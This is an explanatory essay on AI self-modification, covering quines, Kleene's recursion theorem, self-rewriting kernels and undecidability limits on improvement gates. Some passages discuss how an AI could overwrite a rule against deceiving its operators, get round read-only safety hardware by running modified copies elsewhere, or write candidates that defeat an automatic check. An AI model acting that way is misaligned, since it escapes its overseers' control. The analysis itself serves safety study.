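# Can a general AI gain full control over its own source code, and what limits self-modification in principle?

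## What full control over one's own code would mean

Self-modification is a change that a system makes to the code, weights or settings that determine its own later behaviour. Simple programs do this routinely, as when a spam filter adjusts its own thresholds as mail comes in. General AI, meaning a machine that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, raises harder questions because that work includes programming, so the machine could edit its own program. Writers on AI disagree about how far this could go. Some hold that such a machine could turn itself into anything, including something with different motives. Others hold that logic or information theory rules this out, or that the machine could do it but would choose not to.

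*Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces the idea of self-improving software to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that programmers imitate a child's mind and then educate it, and to work by I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and John von Neumann published in the 1960s. Good expected that a machine cleverer than any person would design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Minsky wrote of a machine that improves "both itself and its model of itself". Improving itself and improving its model of itself are separate abilities, and much of the disagreement about self-modification comes from treating them as one.

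### An argument in a comment thread

A short argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, contains most of the positions in rough form. It began with an aside in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Fake Causality* (2007), an essay about phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. Yudkowsky argues that the chemists looked at the result of an experiment and then fitted phlogiston to it, and that people fall for such explanations because they do not separately track what a theory predicts and what the evidence suggests about the theory. A properly designed AI, he says, would notice the mistake just by tracking the two correctly. He adds in a parenthesis that humans, sadly, cannot rewrite their own code as such an AI could.

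Some years later, probably in 2012, a commenter called royf objected that humans rewrite their own code all the time, since every change in a brain that affects its later workings is a rewrite. The commenter was new to the site, where royf's essay *The Bayesian Agent* (2012) appeared that September. Other readers thought the objection missed the point. One of them expected an advanced AI to be able to edit any part of its code "however it desires". In royf's view this was a misconception, because desires describe behaviour and are not part of the mechanism. The critic replied that an AI with low-level access to its code could work out how its desires arise from that code, and then change it however it wanted.

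royf then argued on mathematical grounds, claiming that complete control of one's own code, "in the strict sense", contradicts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and that information theory confines an agent to "typical" changes, a small subset of the possible ones. An AI might rewrite itself better than a human does, royf said, but the difference would be one of degree. The same critic called the claim about Gödel trivially false, asking how the theorem could stop an AI made of zeros and ones in some physical medium from altering any of them. royf granted that nothing stops it, but restated the claim to say that the mathematics keeps an agent from ever being in a state in which it will in fact make certain changes. royf also admitted to having no proof.

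Another commenter then asked what "complete control" meant. A program can overwrite itself with random bits, or wait until it meets a different program and copy that program's code over its own. Either procedure could produce any program, which looks like complete control, so royf must have meant something else.

### Code, weights and goals

royf's opening comment in the thread includes a good plain account. Code is a state of a piece of memory that makes the computing hardware operate in a certain way. The same memory could hold a letter or a photograph, and only a tiny share of its possible states will run without failing. A program is therefore a string of symbols, and it is also data: another program can read it, copy it or change it like any other text. A machine with a suitable design can write code into its memory and then run what it has written. The string it changes may be its own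 program.

Programmers write source code in a programming language, and a competent colleague can usually tell what a given line is for by reading it. Most current AI is built on neural networks, whose source code is fairly short and consists largely of instructions to multiply and add. What a network does with its input depends on its weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the outputs are good. A machine can overwrite a file of weights as easily as it can overwrite text, but the file is harder to understand because nothing in it states what each number is for. Here, an AI's "code" includes its weights if it has any.

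A utility function is a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. An agent with such a rule compares the outcomes its actions could bring about and picks the action that scores best. Theorists like utility functions because they state motives exactly, and one can imagine editing an exact statement. Some programs have a line of code that contains this rule, but a neural network need not have one.

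### Access, reach, foresight and willingness

Here is a program with four lines. It plays a board game in which pieces advance and capture one another.

```
1  rule = 3 × pieces captured + 1 × squares advanced
2  each turn: score every legal move by the rule
3             play the move with the highest score
4  after a lost game: add 1 to the first number in line 1
```

Line 1 is a crude utility function that scores moves instead of outcomes, and line 4 edits it. Suppose one move captures a piece and advances one square, scoring 4, and another advances five squares without a capture, scoring 5. The program plays the long advance. After two lost games, line 4 has raised the first number in line 1 to 5, so the capture now scores 6 and the program plays it. The program is not clever, but it has modified itself in the full sense of the definition.

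*Access* is the ability to read and overwrite every part of one's own code. A program has full access if the operating system lets it read and write its entire file. Many systems have less. Yampolskiy reports that Nivel and colleagues use the term "bounded autonomy" for a system that cannot modify some of its own elements.

*Reach* is the set of programs a system can turn itself into, given its present code and its inputs. Here the inputs are the opponent's moves, which decide who wins, and line 4 only ever adds 1 to the number at the start of line 1. That number can become 4, 5 or 50, but never −3, so the program can never become one that avoids captures. Full access to the file doesn't change this, because the program has no instruction that would write −3 there.

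If line 4 instead installed whatever rule the opponent types in after a lost game, the program's access would stay the same, but its reach would grow to every rule that fits into the memory. The added reach would come from the opponent, since the program could generate no more rules on its own than before. The program in the comment thread that copies a stranger's code gets its enormous reach the same way.

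*Foresight* is the ability to predict, before making a change, how the changed system will behave. The new version lacks this ability. Its opponent can type in two pages of instructions with nested loops, and the program will install them without being able to predict whether they will make it win, lose or get stuck forever in the middle of a turn.

Foresight is easy to provide if one gives up some reach. Suppose the opponent may only replace the 3 and the 1 in line 1 with whole numbers from −9 to 9, which leaves 361 possible rules. If the game is also short enough for the program to play out every continuation in advance, the program can work out exactly how it would play under each rule before installing any of them.

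*Willingness* is whether a system would choose a change, judged by its current motives. Suppose line 4 installs a new pair of numbers only if the resulting games would score higher under the rule already in line 1, or if an operator presses a key that forces the edit through. The opponent types −3 and 1. The program predicts that it would then avoid captures. Its present rule gives 3 points for every capture, so those games score lower than the ones it plays already, and line 1 stays as it is. The program is unwilling to make the edit even though it has access to the line, the edit is within its reach (the operator's key would bring it about), and it can foresee the consequences.

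The example also shows how two of these senses, reach and willingness, can overlap. Without the operator's key, −3 is out of the program's reach because the program rejects that change every time. The two senses are still worth distinguishing, because the original program had no instruction that could write −3, while the last version has a working one that is blocked only by the current scoring rule. With a different number in line 1, the same line 4 might allow the edit.

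Separating the four senses shows that the commenters disagreed less than they thought. The critic who asked how Gödel could stop a machine from altering bits was talking about access, and was right. The commenter with the random string was talking about reach. royf's point about "typical" changes also concerns reach, but it is a much stronger and less obvious claim about which programs an agent has any real chance of becoming. The appeal to Gödel makes the most sense as a claim about foresight. The remark that an AI could make whatever changes it wanted doesn't address which changes it would want.

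### What no program can work out about all programs

Logic bears most on control in the sense of foresight, through three results from the 1930s that often come up in this debate.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and every input. The proof depends on programs also being data, so that a program can take another program's text, or its own, as input. Suppose a perfect tester existed. One could then write a second program that takes any program's text and uses the tester to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the result is yes, the second program loops forever, and if the result is no, it stops. When the second program is given its own text, either result is wrong, so a perfect tester cannot exist.

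Many particular cases are still easy to decide. The game player with 361 possible rules always finishes its turn, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each of a limited number of moves. A tester that may answer "don't know" is also possible, and useful. Turing's result rules out any single method that works for every program. The version of the game player that installs arbitrary typed instructions would need such a method to guarantee that it never gets stuck while still accepting every harmless rule.

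Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, from 1931, are about formal theories, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer could check any proof. The first theorem is that if such a theory is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its denial) and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there are statements it can neither prove nor refute. Pavlovic and Pavlovic, in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, give the familiar version, that some statements are true but not provable. They add that a theory can be extended with new axioms to prove ever more true statements, which is how science normally proceeds, and they report that Gödel himself came to agree. Each extended theory will still have statements it can't decide, but the theorem does not imply that any truth is unprovable in every theory.

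By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, so any that does is inconsistent. Writers on AI use this result to reason about agents that search for proofs before they act. For example, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses what a theory can prove about an agent's code to arrive at a theory that asserts its own consistency, and concludes that this theory is inconsistent. The theorem gives no reason to doubt any particular theory, and a stronger theory can often prove the consistency of a weaker one.

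A program can hold a complete copy of its own code and change any symbol in it. Gödel's incompleteness theorems don't prevent this, because they are about what formal theories can prove. They would limit self-modification only if changes depended on proofs, for instance if the AI altered its code only after proving that the alteration was safe. Whether an AI would have to work that way is a design question that the theorems don't settle.

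Another argument against complete foresight does not rely on Gödel or Turing. Yampolskiy writes in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, so it has none left to record the result, and any memory it adds becomes part of what it must model. This is a sound reason to doubt that a system could simulate itself in every detail while running, but foresight seldom requires that much detail. For example, the game player can tell whether its successor (the system that will exist after the change) will still favour captures by looking only at the first number in line 1.

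### Modification, weak improvement and strong improvement

Access, reach, foresight and willingness describe the system that makes a change. Yampolskiy's three-level scheme, the usual one, sorts the changes themselves by what they achieve. The University of Louisville's repository lists his paper on it as withdrawn, but the scheme is a set of definitions and does not rest on any result that could turn out false.

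Yampolskiy's lowest level is *self-modification*, in a narrower sense than the one used here. It changes how the code looks but not the underlying algorithm. Virus writers use it to evade detection software, and software companies use it to make their products harder to reverse-engineer. In the game player, rewriting "1 × squares advanced" in line 1 as "squares advanced × 1" would be a change of this kind, and the program would play exactly as before.

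*Weak self-improvement* makes a program better at its task, usually by tuning it. Yampolskiy's standard example is genetic algorithms, which breed variants of a solution, score them by a fixed fitness measure and keep the best. Line 4 of the original program, which adds 1 after each defeat, is at least an attempt at this. Returns tend to fall off quickly. Yampolskiy imagines someone taking a program that speeds up other programs and running it on its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more rounds there would be nothing left to gain. He borrows Yudkowsky's explanation that in such systems the component doing the optimising only changes another component and is never improved itself.

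*Strong self-improvement*, or recursive self-improvement, does include that part. Such a system can repeatedly replace its original algorithm with a completely different one, and should become better at improving itself each time. By Yampolskiy's definition, inventing a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory would not. The game player would rewrite line 4 into a better way of finding rules, then use the new line 4 to find a still better one. Yampolskiy knew of no working software of this kind in 2015. In the direct form, the system makes all the changes itself. He also allows for an indirect form, in which a program and human scientists, or several programs, improve one another.

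Every strong improvement is an improvement, and every improvement is a modification, but these levels do not correspond to the four senses of control. For example, a virus that scrambles its own code may have access to all of it, and a system could improve itself strongly by trial and error, with little foresight about any single change. After enough rounds of strong improvement, hardly any of the original code may be left, which makes it unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Yampolskiy suggests avoiding this problem by describing such a system as trying to build a different system that is better than itself at achieving the same goals.

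That description assumes the goals carry over. Yampolskiy leaves open whether a self-improving system must be able to change every part of its code, or whether some parts, such as the encoded goals or the module that checks proposed changes, must stay the same from one generation to the next. He compares such fixed parts to the stretches of DNA that remain nearly identical across related species.

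## The view that no part of its code is out of an AI's reach

People who think that no part of an AI's code is out of its reach can point out that a program can obtain its complete text without outside help, use that text to compute an altered version of itself, and replace even the part of itself that makes the replacements. This is a stronger case than the example of a program that edits its own file, because such a program has access to its code only if the operating system allows it.

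### How a program can produce its own text

A finite string cannot contain a complete copy of itself as a part, because a part is shorter than the whole. Suppose a 1,000-character program must carry its own text in order to print it. The copy takes up 1,000 characters and the print instruction takes a few more, so the program is now longer than 1,000 characters and the copy is out of date. Each update to the copy makes the program longer again, so the copy never catches up. A program that cannot read its own file therefore seems unable to ever have its whole text to work with.

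The solution is to store some of the text and compute the rest. It works in English too:

> Write the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the entire line. The phrase appears in the line twice, once as the instruction and once, in quotation marks, as the text it works on.

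Programmers call a program that prints exactly its own text, without reading any file, a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who studied sentences of this sort. Here is a short one in the language Python:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The part before the second semicolon stores a template under the name `c`, with a gap marked `%r`. The last part, `print(c % c)`, fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. (Python turns the doubled `%%` in a template into a single `%`.) The printed line therefore starts with `c = `, continues with the quoted template, and ends with `; print(c % c)`, so it matches the program exactly. The program is 41 characters long and the template only 21, so the program does not store a full copy of itself.

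A program can do more with its own text than print it. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved a result, now called the second recursion theorem, that covers every use a program could make of its own text. In *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Moschovakis (2010) discusses eighteen results in logic that depend on the theorem, and notes that Kleene stated and proved it in two lines of a short paper.

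Fenner (2024) gives a plain version of the theorem in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*. For any task A that takes the text of a program and a further input w, there is a program R that, given only w, does exactly what A would do with R's own text and w. If A is "print the text", R is a quine. If A is "compare the text with w", R can recognise itself. If A is "change the fifth line of the text and output the result", R outputs a modified version of itself.

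The proof is short enough to follow in full. Let F be a program that takes the text of any program M and writes out a new program with two instructions:

1. Run M on M's own text, and call the output r.
2. Do task A with r and w.

F only writes the new program and never runs M. Now give F its own text as input, and call the program it writes R. The first instruction in R is to run F on F's own text and call the output r. R is what F writes from its own text, so r is the text of R. The second instruction then does task A with that text and w, as the theorem requires.

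Fenner points out that R computes its own text during the first part of each run, rather than starting with it in memory. The theorem holds for every general-purpose programming language, so a programmer can write "get my own text" as a step in any program and be sure that some program carries it out.

Hartley Rogers later proved an equivalent theorem about rewriting. If a computable procedure turns every program into a program, at least one program will behave the same after the procedure as before. For example, adding "print the letter a" to the start of every program makes no difference to a program that prints the letter a forever.

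### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

John von Neumann arrived at much the same design in the late 1940s, while asking how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Machine tools make things simpler than themselves, while living things have offspring at least as complex as themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe his answer in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, based on the text that Arthur Burks published in 1966.

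The imagined machine floats in a container with a practically unlimited supply of simple parts. It consists of three units and a tape. The constructor can read any tape and build the machine it describes. The copier duplicates any tape without interpreting it, and the controller makes the other two work in the right order. The tape describes the three units but not itself. To reproduce the machine, the controller has the copier make two copies of the tape. The constructor then follows one copy to build three new units, and the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

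The constructor follows the tape as instructions, and the copier copies it as a row of marks. A quine uses its template in the same two ways. Because the copier duplicates the tape, the tape doesn't need to include a description of itself, which would lengthen it endlessly.

Von Neumann also allowed for a fourth unit, which could serve any purpose. If the tape describes it, every descendant has one. A random change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring sterile, but a change to the description of the fourth unit can pass to all later generations. Some descendants may then be more complicated than the machine that started the line. Von Neumann thought this required a minimum size. Machines below it could only produce machines simpler than themselves, while above it the process could "become explosive". He never defined complication exactly,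 so the threshold remained informal.

### Degrees of self-reference

A quine can copy itself but does not change anything. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, places self-modifying systems on a scale by how much of themselves they can change and how much they can inspect. At the far end, a "fully self-referential" agent can directly observe and modify any aspect of itself.

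Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that an agent with no fixed parts has the highest ceiling on what it can learn to do, because any fixed part limits how good an agent can become. Making that part changeable can't lower the limit, since the agent could always restore the part to its old value. He adds that the learning process might keep the agent from reaching its ceiling. The argument is about the best an agent could become, so an agent with more freedom to change itself may still end up worse than one with less.

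Schaul traces such designs back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1993. The early ones were not meant to be practical, but Schaul expected that to change because language models can read and write code. Some more recent systems are partway along his scale. Zhang and colleagues mention one, the Gödel Agent, which rewrites the ordinary code around a language model but not the model itself.

### A program that reads, tests and rewrites itself

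Zhang and colleagues, in a preprint from July 2026, describe a fully self-referential program in mathematical terms and set out to prove that it can turn itself into any program. It runs a loop with four steps:

1. *Read.* The program computes its own complete text, as Kleene's theorem allows.
2. *Simulate.* It runs that text on a built-in simulator for at most T steps and keeps a record of what happens.
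3. *Evaluate.* An evaluator turns the record into a verdict, such as a score or a yes or no.
4. *Modify.* A modifier takes the verdict and the text and writes out a new text, the successor, which then runs in place of the old program.

The successor program is e′ = M(V(f(e))), where e is the current program's text, f is the simulator, V is the evaluator and M is the modifier. The simulator and evaluator pass on the text along with their results, so the modifier can change the text.

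The limit of T steps guarantees that the simulation ends, which the proof needs because Rogers's theorem applies to procedures that always finish. But the limit also stops the simulated copy before it evaluates or modifies anything. The copy first reads its own text and then starts its own T-step simulation, which it cannot finish in time because recording T steps takes at least T steps. The modifier may also run the simulator on altered texts before choosing one, which is closer to what people usually mean by testing a change.

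The program's text consists of a description and a body, which correspond to von Neumann's tape and units. The body has three parts. The kernel contains the simulator, the code that recovers the text, and a supervisor that runs the loop. A short block of settings specifies the evaluator, the modifier, the number T and the place in the code where execution begins. The rest is payload, which can hold any data. Whenever the modifier changes the body, it also writes a matching description. The successor will run the same loop as long as the kernel is intact and the chosen evaluator and modifier always finish. Kleene's theorem is needed only once, to obtain the first program.

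### How the program replaces its own kernel

The kernel is the hardest part to change because it carries out the changes. If a program overwrites the instruction that it is executing and keeps running, whatever it has just written determines what it does next, and most strings of symbols would make it fail. Zhang and colleagues get around this with a handoff in three steps:

- *Install.* The old kernel writes the code of a new kernel into the payload, where it sits as data and does nothing.
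- *Delegate.* The old kernel changes the setting for where execution begins, so that the new kernel will run next.
- *Rewrite.* The new kernel, now running, overwrites the old one.

The board-game program from the previous section could replace line 4, which changes its scoring rule, in the same way. While line 4 is still in use, the program writes a better method into a new line 5. It then changes the instruction that sends it to line 4 after a lost game so that it goes to line 5 instead. Once line 5 is running, the program deletes line 4. At every stage the program has a working line for changing itself.

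One program in the comment thread overwrites itself with random bits. This takes no intelligence and almost never produces an intelligent agent, so the program is weak evidence of how much of its own code an AI can change. The handoff also helps answer this objection, because an agent that uses it can put all its skill into designing the new kernel and remains a working agent throughout.

Zhang and colleagues state the result for every candidate kernel, which is a little too broad, because the new kernel must be able to perform the last step. A kernel of random symbols would take over at the second step and be unable to continue. With that restriction, the result seems right, and it is the best reason to think that a program can change the part of itself that makes the changes.

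### Does it follow that every program is reachable?

Zhang and colleagues then present what they call the completeness theorem. They claim that any program that has the layout described above and runs the loop can reach every possible program text in a finite number of steps, and that every program along the way, except perhaps the last, still runs the loop. They also claim that each part of the body can be rewritten along some such path.

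The proof starts with a target text, t, and has two phases. In the first, the evaluator accepts everything, and the modifier keeps replacing the payload with the next string from a list of all strings, shortest first. Eventually the payload contains t. In the second phase, a different modifier ignores its input and writes out t, which then replaces the whole program.

"Sooner or later" can be a very long time. If texts consist of zeros and ones and the target has 1,000 of them, the list contains more than 10³⁰⁰ shorter strings. The search is also unnecessary, because the modifier in the second phase already contains t and could have written it out at the first step. The objection about random bits applies fully here, because a program that counts through all possible strings and accepts every one runs the loop in a formal sense but hardly uses any intelligence.

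A more serious problem is the choice of modifier. Under the paper's definition, a step applies the evaluator and modifier stored in the current program to that program's text. Without outside input, each program therefore has only one possible sequence of successors. The proof contradicts this in two places. It gives the starting program a modifier that counts through strings, regardless of which modifier that program actually has. It then switches to the modifier that writes t, although the counting modifier changes only the payload and so would go on to the next string.

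One counterexample is a program whose stored modifier returns the text unchanged. It has the right layout and runs the loop, but its successor is always itself.

Under the definitions given, the theorem fails for every starting program. Only a program that runs the loop can take a step, so a path ends when it reaches a program that does not run the loop. Each starting program has only one path, so it can reach at most one of the infinitely many programs that do not run the loop. For example, no starting program can reach both a program that prints "yes" and stops and one that prints "no" and stops.

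The proof establishes a weaker claim than the theorem states. It shows that for every target, there is a modifier that would take a program of this design to it. The theorem requires a single program that can reach every target with the modifier it already has. The weaker claim is still a strong result about access, because it means the design protects no part of the code, including the kernel, from a modifier that would change it. It does not establish which targets a particular agent can reach, and that range may be as limited as the first board-game program's.

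Someone who believes in unlimited reach could reply that real AI systems receive input, and that different inputs could lead the same system to different successors. That is true, but what the system can become then depends on its inputs as well as its code. One could also point out that the modifier in an advanced AI, unlike a counter, might be as versatile as a good programmer and able to write any text it had a reason to write. But which reasons it has, and which it finds convincing, would also depend on its code and inputs.

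### Does a program need a description of itself?

The completeness theorem was supposed to show that a body with a description of itself is enough for unlimited self-modification. Zhang and colleagues also argue for the converse, that a system capable of unlimited self-modification must have this structure. They assume self-containment, meaning that nothing outside the system supplies any of its code, and directedness, meaning that the system computes each change itself from its text and inputs. Random damage and edits by an outside programmer don't count as directed changes, but the system may use outside rewards to decide between changes.

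Suppose a finite system meets both conditions and can write any content into any region of its code while keeping this ability. An empty edit changes nothing, so to make one, the system must output its own complete text. It cannot contain a literal copy of that text, and nobody supplies one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it stores a shorter description of its body, along with machinery that expands the description into the full text.

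No system could have quite the ability they describe, because one that filled its entire code with zeros could make no further edits. The theorem must be restricted to changes that leave the editing machinery working.

The argument also assumes that a system changes itself by writing out its whole successor, but many programs change only part of themselves. Line 4 of the board-game program alters one number in line 1 without using the other lines. A processor that can write a given symbol at a given address can change any cell of its memory without a description of the rest. Such a description would still help a system work out which changes are worth making, but this proof is only about producing the successor's text.

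Self-containment is rare in practice. Most programs could get their own text from the computer they run on, and Zhang and colleagues agree that such a program needs no description of itself. They don't consider its self-modification autonomous, because it depends on outside help. This seems strict, since the program also depends on that computer for electricity and every calculation. The design with a description still matters to the case for full access, because it works even when the program can't get its text from its surroundings.

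### Can a rule in the code be permanent?

Zhang and colleagues call their conclusion for AI safety "no internal hard invariants". An invariant is something that stays the same through every change. Suppose developers write a rule into an AI's code that it must never deceive its operators. According to the paper, some series of self-modifications overwrites this rule. The developers could have the evaluator reject any change to the rule, but the evaluator is also code, and the protection is gone once a change to the evaluator goes through. The rule can be unconditionally safe only if something outside the program enforces it, such as hardware, other software or people, and the program cannot write to whatever enforces it.

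This conclusion depends on the completeness theorem and has the same weakness. A modifier that would delete the rule exists, but a particular AI may not have it, or anything that would ever lead to it. The program that always returns its own text unchanged keeps all its rules forever, with no outside enforcement. The original board-game program never changes line 2. A rule can therefore be permanent because of how the rest of the program works.

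Zhang and colleagues describe protection by an evaluator as "a policy, not a structural constraint", and in that form the point is sound. If a system can write to all of its own code, a rule in the code is only as safe as the parts that decide on changes. If those parts are as simple as line 4, a programmer can read them and confirm that the rule will stay. This may be impossible in a more complicated system, and the paper includes a proof that no general procedure can identify which changes are improvements. They recommend keeping safety rules where the program cannot write to them, giving people a veto over changes, and having outsiders audit the system periodically.

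### What read-only hardware can protect

Hardware is the clearest counterexample to the view that an AI can always change all of its code. Manufacturers make memory chips that a processor can read but not write to. If an AI's utility function is on such a chip, the AI has no access to it in the sense used here, however intelligent it is. But the chip has to hold the part that must not change. Keeping instructions and data in separate memories doesn't by itself prevent self-modification, because a program can read data and execute it as instructions.

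The usual reply is that the AI could emulate a modified version of itself by copying its code into writable memory, changing the copy and running it on a simulator. If the board-game program were on a read-only chip, for example, it could not change the 3 in line 1, which makes captures valuable. But with a simulator added, it could make a copy with −3 in that place and work out which moves the copy would play.

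The code on the chip determines what the program does with those moves. If line 3 on the chip still plays whichever move scores highest under the original rule, the program can compute in detail how it would play if it avoided captures, but it will keep capturing. Similarly, people can work out what someone ruthless would do in their position without becoming ruthless. A system that uses emulation to get around a restriction on what it can compute may still be bound by a restriction on what it does.

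The chip might instead hold only an instruction to play whatever move a program in ordinary memory produces. It would then be an interpreter, and the rule that decides the moves would be in ordinary memory, where the system could change it. Neural networks are closer to this case. Even if the short code that multiplies and adds were on a read-only chip, the network's behaviour would still depend on its weights. To protect a network's motives in hardware, designers would have to freeze at least some of the weights, which might also prevent useful learning.

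A read-only chip also protects only the machine it is in. An AI that can run programs on other computers could start a modified copy there, and that copy would be a successor even though the original was unchanged. A complete barrier also has to cover what the AI can run on other computers.

Schaul concedes that even in a fully self-referential agent, the computer's basic operations, its physical material and ultimately the laws of physics always remain fixed. Strictly speaking, then, no AI could have access to everything that determines its behaviour. Someone who thinks an AI can access all of its code can accept this without giving up much, because a general-purpose processor can run any program that fits into its memory. An AI that cannot alter its processor may therefore still be able to alter everything that makes it different from other programs on the same machine.

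## The view that logic denies an AI full control

People who think that logic denies an AI full control accept that a program can rewrite any part of its own code. But they argue that no procedure can work out, for every possible change, how the changed program will behave. An AI could then turn itself into something it had not foreseen, and they think such an AI does not fully control what it becomes.

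The argument based on Turing's halting problem is stronger than the comment thread's appeal to Gödel, which affects only systems that rely on formal proof. Results derived from the halting problem apply to every method a computer can carry out, including simulation, testing and the trained judgement of a neural network. Greater intelligence does not help if it is itself a program, because the results hold for every possible program.

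### Rice's theorem

Turing's result is about whether programs stop. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended it to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any yes-or-no question whose answer depends only on a program's behaviour (which outputs it gives for which inputs), as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No program can answer such a question correctly for all programs, so logicians call the question undecidable.

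*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples whether a program ever outputs the letter X and whether an agent ever takes an action outside its permitted set. The length of a program's text can be found by counting its characters, and the theorem does not apply to it because two programs can behave identically but differ in length.

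The proof turns a tester for behaviour into a tester for halting. Suppose someone has a tester that reads the text of any game-playing program and always reports correctly whether it would ever capture a piece. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new player that does the following on each turn:

1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. Capture a piece if possible, and otherwise play any legal move.

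If M stops on w, the player reaches step 2 and will capture a piece in some game. If M runs forever, the player never moves. The tester's answer about the player would therefore show whether M stops on w. M and w could be anything, so the tester would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for other questions about behaviour, with a different action in step 2.

An AI also reacts to its surroundings, which may be partly random. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends Rice's theorem to such agents by treating the task and the random events as part of the input. So, given an exact definition of deception, no method can determine for every possible change whether the changed AI would ever deceive its operators.

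### A change that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

Rice's theorem shows that every tester fails on some program, but it does not identify the program. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct such a program for a system that changes itself only when an automatic check approves. The check, called a gate, always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed change. It might be a set of tests or a second AI model that reviews code. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them.

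Moser and colleagues prove that no gate is both sound and complete. A gate can easily be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

Their proof uses a very simple standard of quality. A program scores 1 if it prints 1 and stops when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The current program, p, prints 0, so it scores 0. A candidate to replace it is a real improvement exactly if it prints 1. Now suppose that some gate is both sound and complete, and consider a candidate q with this code:

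```
1  get my own text
2  run the gate on p and my own text
3  if the gate accepts: print 0 and stop
   if the gate rejects: print 1 and stop
```

Kleene's theorem guarantees that line 1 is possible, so no gate can be both sound and complete. If the gate accepts q, q prints 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, q prints 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is not complete.

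The requirement that the gate always halts is essential, because without it the gate could run each candidate and accept it if it ever printed 1. This method never gives a wrong verdict on a replacement for p, but for some candidates it never gives a verdict. Given q, the gate would run q, which would run the gate on q again, and so on forever.

Moser and colleagues show that the proof works for any score that depends only on behaviour, provided that one achievable score is higher than another. The score could be an agent's average success in a complicated environment, for example. In line 3, q then imitates a worse program if the gate accepts and a better one if it rejects.

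Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a fixed current program, the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add the explicit candidate, which they treat as a formal model of a familiar problem, in which AI systems learn to satisfy an evaluation without doing what it was meant to measure. They have written out their three main theorems in Lean, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. This makes a logical error unlikely, although Lean cannot check whether the definitions fit real AI systems.

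A sound gate would lose very little by rejecting q, because q then behaves just like the one-line program "print 1", which the gate could easily accept. One might therefore set a weaker requirement, that the system find some improvement whenever there is one.

### Searching for a single improvement

Moser and colleagues prove that this weaker goal also cannot be achieved in general. In their setup, a generator produces a list of candidates, and a searcher receives the current program and the generator's complete code. The searcher must return an improvement from the list if there is one, and otherwise report that it found none.

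To defeat a given searcher, the proof uses a generator whose list starts with a candidate q and then repeats the current program p forever. When q runs, it runs the searcher on this list. If the searcher picks q, q prints 0, and otherwise it prints 1. Kleene's theorem again provides the self-reference, this time for the generator.

If the searcher returns q, then q prints 0, which is no improvement. If it returns p, that is no improvement either. If it reports that it found no improvement, q prints 1, so the searcher has missed an improvement that was on the list.

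The proof requires the searcher to choose from the list. Without this rule, the searcher could ignore the generator and return "print 1". An AI that writes its own candidates has this freedom, at least for goals as simple as printing 1. The theorem is more relevant to systems in which one component proposes changes, another selects among them, and the proposals can depend on how the selection works.

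### Random, secret and changing gates

The candidate q works by running the gate to predict its verdict. A reliable gate that flips coins is also impossible, even though q cannot predict how the coins will fall. Suppose that such a gate always halts and gives the right verdict on every candidate with a probability of at least two thirds. Moser and colleagues point out that it can use only finitely many coin sequences on any one candidate. An ordinary program could go through all of them, work out how often the gate accepts, and accept if the proportion is at least half. This program would be a sound and complete gate without any randomness, which they have already shown to be impossible.

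If developers keep the gate's code secret, nobody else can write the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists. Moser and colleagues describe secrecy as a defence against a particular attacker, and say it weakens with use because each verdict makes the next easier to predict. Secrecy also fails against an AI with full access to its own code, because the AI can read any gate in that code and write a candidate that depends on the gate's decision.

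A gate can also store a record of earlier candidates, so that it treats the same proposal differently at different times. But at any given moment that record is fixed, so the gate is equivalent to one without memory, and some candidate defeats it. That candidate may change as the record changes.

Moser and colleagues say that their theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a computable procedure. This assumes that no program could reproduce the person's judgement. If a program could, and the person always reached a verdict, a candidate could simulate the reviewer and do the opposite of what the reviewer expected. Nobody can currently build such a simulation, so human review avoids the construction in practice, but this doesn't show that human reviewers are sound or complete.

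### What time limits restore

Real systems rarely wait indefinitely for a result. Moser and colleagues show that a searcher can be reliable if it works within limits it can compute in advance. It considers at most B candidates, allows the generator a fixed number of steps to produce each one, and runs each for at most T steps. A candidate's measured score is 1 if it prints 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The searcher tries all B candidates and returns the first whose measured score beats that of the current program. If the generator produces every candidate in time, the searcher finds a measured improvement whenever the candidates include one, and it never returns a program that isn't a measured improvement.

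The self-referential candidate fails here because it runs out of time. To do the opposite of what the searcher predicts, it would have to run the searcher inside itself. But the searcher runs candidates for up to T steps, so the whole search takes longer than T steps. The candidate reaches its T-step limit before the search finishes, so its measured score is 0.

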